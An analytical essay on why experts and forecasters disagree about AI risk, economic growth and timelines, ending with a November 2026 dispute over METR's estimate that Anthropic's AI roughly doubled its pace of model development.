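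Rosenberg and colleagues trace these differences to the groups' broader outlooks. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The groups also differed in method, because the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds a difference in their models of the world, which is that sceptics see it as more resilient.

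Several commenters on the institute's summary interpreted the result differently. One pointed out that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can cite the past. The concerned group might therefore use long arguments because its position requires them, not because it favors them in general. Another suspected bias, arguing that people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. A third asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only on AI, that looks more like special pleading than a difference in outlook. The project did not test this because it covered only AI.

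The way the organisers chose participants also limits the conclusions. Every sceptic had kept a low estimate through four months of the tournament, so the project had selected people who had already heard opposing arguments and not been persuaded. With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's estimate. The results show that informed, patient opponents can remain far apart, but a random sample of experts might have changed their estimates more.

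### Growth forecasts under fixed AI scenarios

Two people can expect different economic growth because they expect AI to develop differently, or because they disagree about how the same AI would affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that separated these two reasons. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

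Each respondent gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

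Respondents then forecast US economic growth, both overall and under each scenario. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth over the five years leading up to each date.

| | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
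| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These answers allow a partial swap test. Replacing the median economist's view of AI with certainty that progress will be rapid raises the growth forecast for 2030 by only 0.8 points. But among economists who assume rapid progress, the middle half of forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points. No group's median comes near the 30% annual growth that some theorists have discussed.

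Karger and colleagues divided the total variance of the economists' forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

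Disagreement about the economy is therefore over 50 times as large as disagreement about AI. Both are small compared with the uncertainty individual economists report, so the similar medians in the first table don't mean that anyone is confident.

This finding contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about AI and not about economics. The two claims may describe different people. Some people in the AI industry expect systems far beyond the rapid scenario, and the survey's scale did not include that view. Two economists who both assumed the rapid scenario may also have imagined different AI systems, in which case some of the 16.1% is disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions made the same changes, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and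 slower progress in robotics.

The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed more about the chance of slow progress than about anything else on the AI side. This makes the 0.3% too low, but the correction can't be large because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points.

Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference, but people who agree to spend eight hours on forecasts may be unusual in other ways. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards them.

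### The case for slow diffusion

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, adds that the 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

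The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will spread slowly through the economy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own limits, so AI can improve quickly while its economic effects take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work to suit them.

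Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI is already spreading unusually fast, because workers can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to reorganise. They also argued that AI companies could automate their own research before the rest of the economy had changed much. If so, slow adoption elsewhere would not hold back AI. Both sides know the history of electricity, but they disagree about whether it is a good guide to a technology that may partly automate its own adoption and improvement.

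### How wording changes the answers

The results of all these studies depend on how people interpret the questions, and critics have found that wording greatly affected answers to the institute's surveys. In one published in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

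The sceptics and the concerned group answered the same question, so its wording alone cannot explain why the sceptics said 0.1% and the concerned group said 25%. But the sceptics' figure is hard to take literally, because people have little practice in telling 0.1% from 0.001%, and the form of the question may determine which one they write down.

A question in the institute's regular panel survey on AI used the same kind of scenarios as the economists' study. In late 2025, critics objected that even its slow scenario included robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do an assistant's hour-long tasks, and that respondents had no option for less progress. One of the survey's authors answered that respondents had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some panel members had even complained that the slow scenario described what AI could already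 do.

The other objection was that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 51% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will recognise it, and a 49% chance of almost no progress. They expect nearly the whole panel to agree either way, so it is unclear whether they should answer 51% or 100% for the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report to describe the answers as predicted shares of the panel.

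Other organisations' surveys have similar problems. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date by which AI would outperform humans at every task was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the same survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of this 69-year difference may be real, because people can keep doing a job after a machine is able to do it. But a critic who took 2047 as the experts' forecast of human-level AI would get a very different impression of their beliefs from one who took 2116.

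### How the forecasts have scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what actually happened on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

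| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 under Bayes' theorem. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the correct ratio is probably much closer to that for a single result.

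Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

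More recent forecasts of AI have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Most of what they predicted would happen within six months took between six and 18 months.

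Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than those of most of the institute's panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

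AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, but writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd attributes his errors partly to method. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. Averaging two models is usually prudent, but here the faster trend continued and the average was too low. He also thinks he underestimated how quickly scores on a hard test rise once they leave the bottom of the scale.

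People who expected little change in the economy have scored better. Most forecasters, including Todd, had predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. This fits the economists' view that AI can improve much faster than the economy changes, but people who expect large effects later would have predicted the same.

### Whether short-term accuracy should decide

These results don't settle whose long-term forecasts to trust. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. In one major comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for only 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much accuracy declines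 over many decades.

In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so neither the more worried nor the less worried forecasters were noticeably more accurate. This is weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant to judging long-term risk, since many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices is little indication of how well someone judges AI.

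Short-term scores are more useful for testing separate parts of a forecast. The results so far are a good reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI improves, but they provide almost no evidence on whether advanced AI would have dangerous goals or whether people could stop it. The sceptics in the 2023 project already expected very powerful AI by 2100, so learning that it will arrive sooner removes only part of their case. People would have less time to solve the problems the sceptics expect them to solve, but the sceptics could still think that killing everyone is very hard.

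More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts' view of how soon such systems arrive by nine to one, but people could still disagree about whether humanity will survive them.

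## The November 2026 dispute over how fast AI speeds up its own development

In November 2026, people who had read METR's public report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disagreed about whether to expect superhuman AI in 2027. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If better AI helps to build still better AI, progress could keep accelerating, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Differences in evidence, models and method all contributed to the disagreement.

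### How METR measured the speed-up

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

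The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best reproduce the actual scores. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, low when the benchmark is much too hard for the model and close to perfect when it is much too easy. The index can therefore compare an old model with a new one that took harder tests, as long as other models took some of the older tests and some of the harder ones.

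If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the company makes 1.9 years of earlier progress in one year. METR found this ratio for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that progress on well-specified tasks was "around twice" as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

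The index supports several other figures:

| Analysis | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest ones | 1.7 |
| METR's alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord's reading, with a one-off jump | 1.4 |

Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than theirs.

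She also describes Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. In the example above, this would be like 5 of the 19 points coming from the jump and 14 from the underlying trend. Someone who accepts this reading should expect 14 points next year, unless another very large run adds a second jump.

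### What outsiders could not see

Only insiders could know how unreleased models had scored. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published the figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that the newer models raised it to 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that the internal models rule out an explanation the public models allowed, in which Mythos was a single step up and the trend was otherwise unchanged. Ord's reading fits the internal models better because it combines a step with a steeper trend.

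Anthropic had also given the public less information than it gave METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and few readers of the public version would have guessed that the figure was so close to two. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

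Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% estimate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

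Publishing the redacted evidence would not have produced agreement. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own team still disagreed after seeing it. Most, but not all, of the project's staff accepted the estimate of a doubling.

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

Outsiders did have the workplace data from OpenAI and Google that Ramez Naam compared with benchmark extrapolations. He estimates that AI can complete research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives about six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long, and about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long.

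Some of this gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes, while an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. That difference could explain all but a factor of three or four of the gap.

The choice of an 80% success rate also matters, because an AI system's horizon is longer at 50% success. The shorter 80% horizon matters more to someone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised. But a tool that works half the time may be very useful to a researcher who can quickly check ten attempts and keep the good ones.

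The workplace data don't directly contradict METR's estimate. Naam shows that AI can do less unaided than benchmarks imply, while METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving and found that AI was helping mainly as an assistant. He also lacked comparable data from Anthropic, which he criticised for publishing less than OpenAI. But his findings weaken the inference from rising benchmark scores to an AI that can do research by itself.

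### How much faster researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling of progress would imply. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

AI improves because companies train models with more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

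Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. AI must then make researchers 4 to 9 times as fast to make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months at the new pace, researchers must be faster than that to sustain it. Cotra guesses about tenfold, meaning that researchers would do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. This would speed up research far more than having ten times as many researchers.

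The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) explains why he changed his mind. One reason is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, so he thinks Anthropic very likely did. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, twice the usual amount of experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps researchers no more than before.

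A simplified version of Cotra's calculation shows what is at stake. If algorithms used to contribute half of progress, and training compute stays on trend, then:

*pace of progress = ½ + ½ × √(labour gain × experiment compute relative to its trend)*

| Pace to explain | Labour gain needed, experiment compute on trend | Labour gain needed, experiment compute at twice its trend | Experiment compute needed if the labour gain is only 1.3 |
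|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 times trend |
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 times trend |
| 1.9 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 6 times trend |

The benchmark trend determines only the product of the two factors. If experiment compute doubles, a pace of 1.9 still implies that researchers are almost four times as fast, while a pace of 1.4 implies that they are only 1.6 times as fast. Ord's objection and Tadepalli's are therefore much stronger together than separately. All these figures would be higher if they accounted for easy ideas being used up.

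What counts as "due to AI" is also unclear. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused the speed-up from those experiments too. But better models can be used to improve their successors immediately, while more experiments require chips and money. Forecasters therefore have to separate the two effects when predicting the next year, even if AI could reasonably be credited with both over the past year.

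According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not determine how much AI contributed.

### Twelve times as fast, or 1.3 times?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This appears to support Cotra's estimate of 10, and she remarks on how well the two figures match.

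METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up one person's work is different from speeding up a company's. It had learned to be careful from its own 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 developers thought afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%. Today's tools are far better, so AI may well save time now, but the trial shows that people can be wrong about even the direction of the effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

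Code output is a more objective measure, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain.

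Tadepalli tests the large estimates by asking what people would give up to keep their AI. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experiment compute than go without frontier models. The first figure assumes that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. Without AI, a team would then need 49 times as many people to work seven times as fast, so one in 49 of the researchers, with AI, could match the whole team without it. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept that trade.

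OpenAI put a similar question to its own staff. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, this implies a labour gain of about 1.3, which Greenblatt's model converts into overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true gain was higher, but not by much.

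This is a better question than asking for a multiple, because people have to consider what they would lose. But it measures the gain over GPT-5.2 rather than the gain over working without AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total gain would be 1.5 × 1.3, or about 2. The answers also come from researchers at another company, who may benefit less than Anthropic's do. The answers are a good reason to doubt the figure of 12, but they don't establish that the gain at Anthropic was close to 1.3.

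### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Five days after METR's publication, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the *AI 2027* group brought their forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) In the *AI 2027* scenario, this speedup comes about five months later.

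They focus on the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Eli Lifland had expected it around 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, usually the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had moved their dates only slightly.

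Several methods gave similar answers:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported gains | mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
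| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The five forecasts are not independent, because most use data from Anthropic and two use METR's estimate of the speed-up directly. The last method gives later dates if the runs must match a pace of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November.

Tadepalli's main objection applies even if METR is entirely right. The group's model treats AI that outperforms experts at everything as another milestone of AI research, so faster research brings it closer. People with longer timelines often dispute this step because they think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect however good the researchers are. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings should not change anyone's view of this step.

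Suppose two people both see a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the autumn of 2027. If that happens, one sees an 80% chance that AI able to outperform experts at everything will follow by the end of the year, and the other sees a 10% chance. Their overall forecasts for this more capable AI are therefore 48% and 6%. Even if further evidence that AI research is accelerating made the second person certain that the superhuman researcher would arrive by autumn, their overall forecast would rise only to 10%.

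Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which he had stopped regarding as a leading competitor. Its new Gemini 4 models did very well on benchmarks, although its published results on automating research looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. If self-improving AI determined which company was ahead, a company with weaker internal models should have found it hard to catch up. He accepts that Anthropic and OpenAI may still have better unreleased models.

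### How to treat a conclusion that nobody outside can check

Aumann's theorem implies that two people who share a prior and trust each other can agree by exchanging estimates, without exchanging the evidence behind them. This makes private evidence seem like a minor problem. METR published its estimate, so readers who trusted it could adopt the number. How much they should change their own estimates depends on their prior and on how often they think such an assessment would be wrong.

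In Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times by November was less than 4%. Assume a prior of 4%, and that METR would certainly report such a speed-up if it were real and would mistakenly report one in 5% of cases if it were not. METR's announcement should then raise the probability that the speed-up is real to about 45%. If the rate of mistaken reports is 20%, the probability should rise to 17%. Someone who started at 50% would end at 95% or 83%, respectively.

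Lifland and colleagues took a different approach by keeping only the model runs that matched 1.7, which treats the speed-up as established and works out what would follow. A result to which a model gives such a low probability may also mean that the model is wrong, and they did look for faults in theirs. Their other evidence may have justified putting the probability well above 45%. But their model's forecast for February 2027 depends on an estimate that METR itself called highly uncertain.

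There are good reasons to think that METR's error rate is low. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the researchers probably didn't just find what they were looking for. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark trend was only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had left unredacted, not the main reason for its conclusion, so criticising the visible evidence doesn't address most of the case. That is a fair reply, but it also means that no outsider could refute METR's conclusion by finding a mistake in the data, which should limit how much weight readers give it.

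Anthropic later supported the conclusion. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which progress is twice as fast as the company's best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in its latest stock-market filing that it had crossed this threshold, judging by both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. Saying so commits the company to stronger security and monitoring, which gave it a reason to be cautious. But a company about to sell shares may also gain from appearing to be ahead, and Anthropic's judgement relies on much the same internal data as METR's.

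Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. The companies had been saying that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks before METR's publication Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asks in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. His question rests on the sound principle that if you can predict that tomorrow's news will raise your estimate, you should raise it today.

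The principle doesn't show that everyone who changed their mind in November had made a mistake. A reader could reasonably have suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating and waited for an outsider to check, without knowing what METR would find. Mowshowitz's criticism applies better to people who believed Anthropic's statements but left their forecasts unchanged.

He only partly accepted the AI Futures Project's view. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Others changed their views a lot. Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Someone who trusts these people may want to revise their own forecast too, but should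 not count each change of mind as separate confirmation, because all of them were reacting to METR.

Tadepalli calls such updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He argues that people who shorten their timelines because of Anthropic's Slack polls should lengthen them somewhat because of OpenAI's survey, whose question was more careful. He also applied this standard to himself, since his first analysis had used a sevenfold labour gain to show that AI could explain the acceleration.

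### Swapping views between Tadepalli and Lifland

If Lifland first adopted Tadepalli's evidence, only OpenAI's survey and Google's latest models, which came out after Lifland's forecast, would be new, since both already had METR's public findings. The new evidence would cast doubt on the self-reported labour gains, but the method that relies on those gains most directly already gives the latest of his dates. The evidence alone would therefore probably change his forecast only a little.

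Adopting Tadepalli's view of experiment compute would matter more. If extra experiments explain about half of the acceleration, AI's own contribution falls from 1.7 to about 1.45. Most runs of the group's August model had predicted less than 1.7, so a lower figure would bring back many of the slower runs, which give later dates. Adding Tadepalli's doubts about the step from AI research to other fields would not change the date for a superhuman AI researcher, but it would lower the chance that AI will outperform experts at everything by the end of 2027.

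In the last swap, Lifland adopts Tadepalli's lower trust in METR's judgement that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. This overlaps with the previous step, because anyone who fully trusts that figure can't attribute much of the acceleration to experiment compute. If Lifland adopted the lower trust first, the change in his forecast would count as a difference in method, but if he first adopted Tadepalli's view of experiment compute, much of the same change would count as a difference in models.

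Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing the ratio of its current experiment compute to the level implied by the earlier trend. A ratio near 1 would rule out Tadepalli's alternative explanation, while a ratio of 4 or 5 would make it hard to attribute most of the speed-up to AI's help to researchers. Anthropic could also ask its researchers OpenAI's question about headcount and computing power, preferably using work without AI as the baseline. McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis of its pace.

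The next few models will provide evidence too. If AI's help is compounding, the capability index should rise even faster in the first half of 2027 than it did in 2026, without a matching rise in experiment compute. If the past year's gains came largely from extra experiments or a single very large training run, the pace should level off once those inputs stop growing faster than usual. Testing the step to AI that outperforms experts at everything requires checking whether AI also improves faster at work that is hard to grade and has little to do with AI research. METR's index covers mostly tasks with checkable answers, so even a much faster rise in the index would not settle that part of the dispute.
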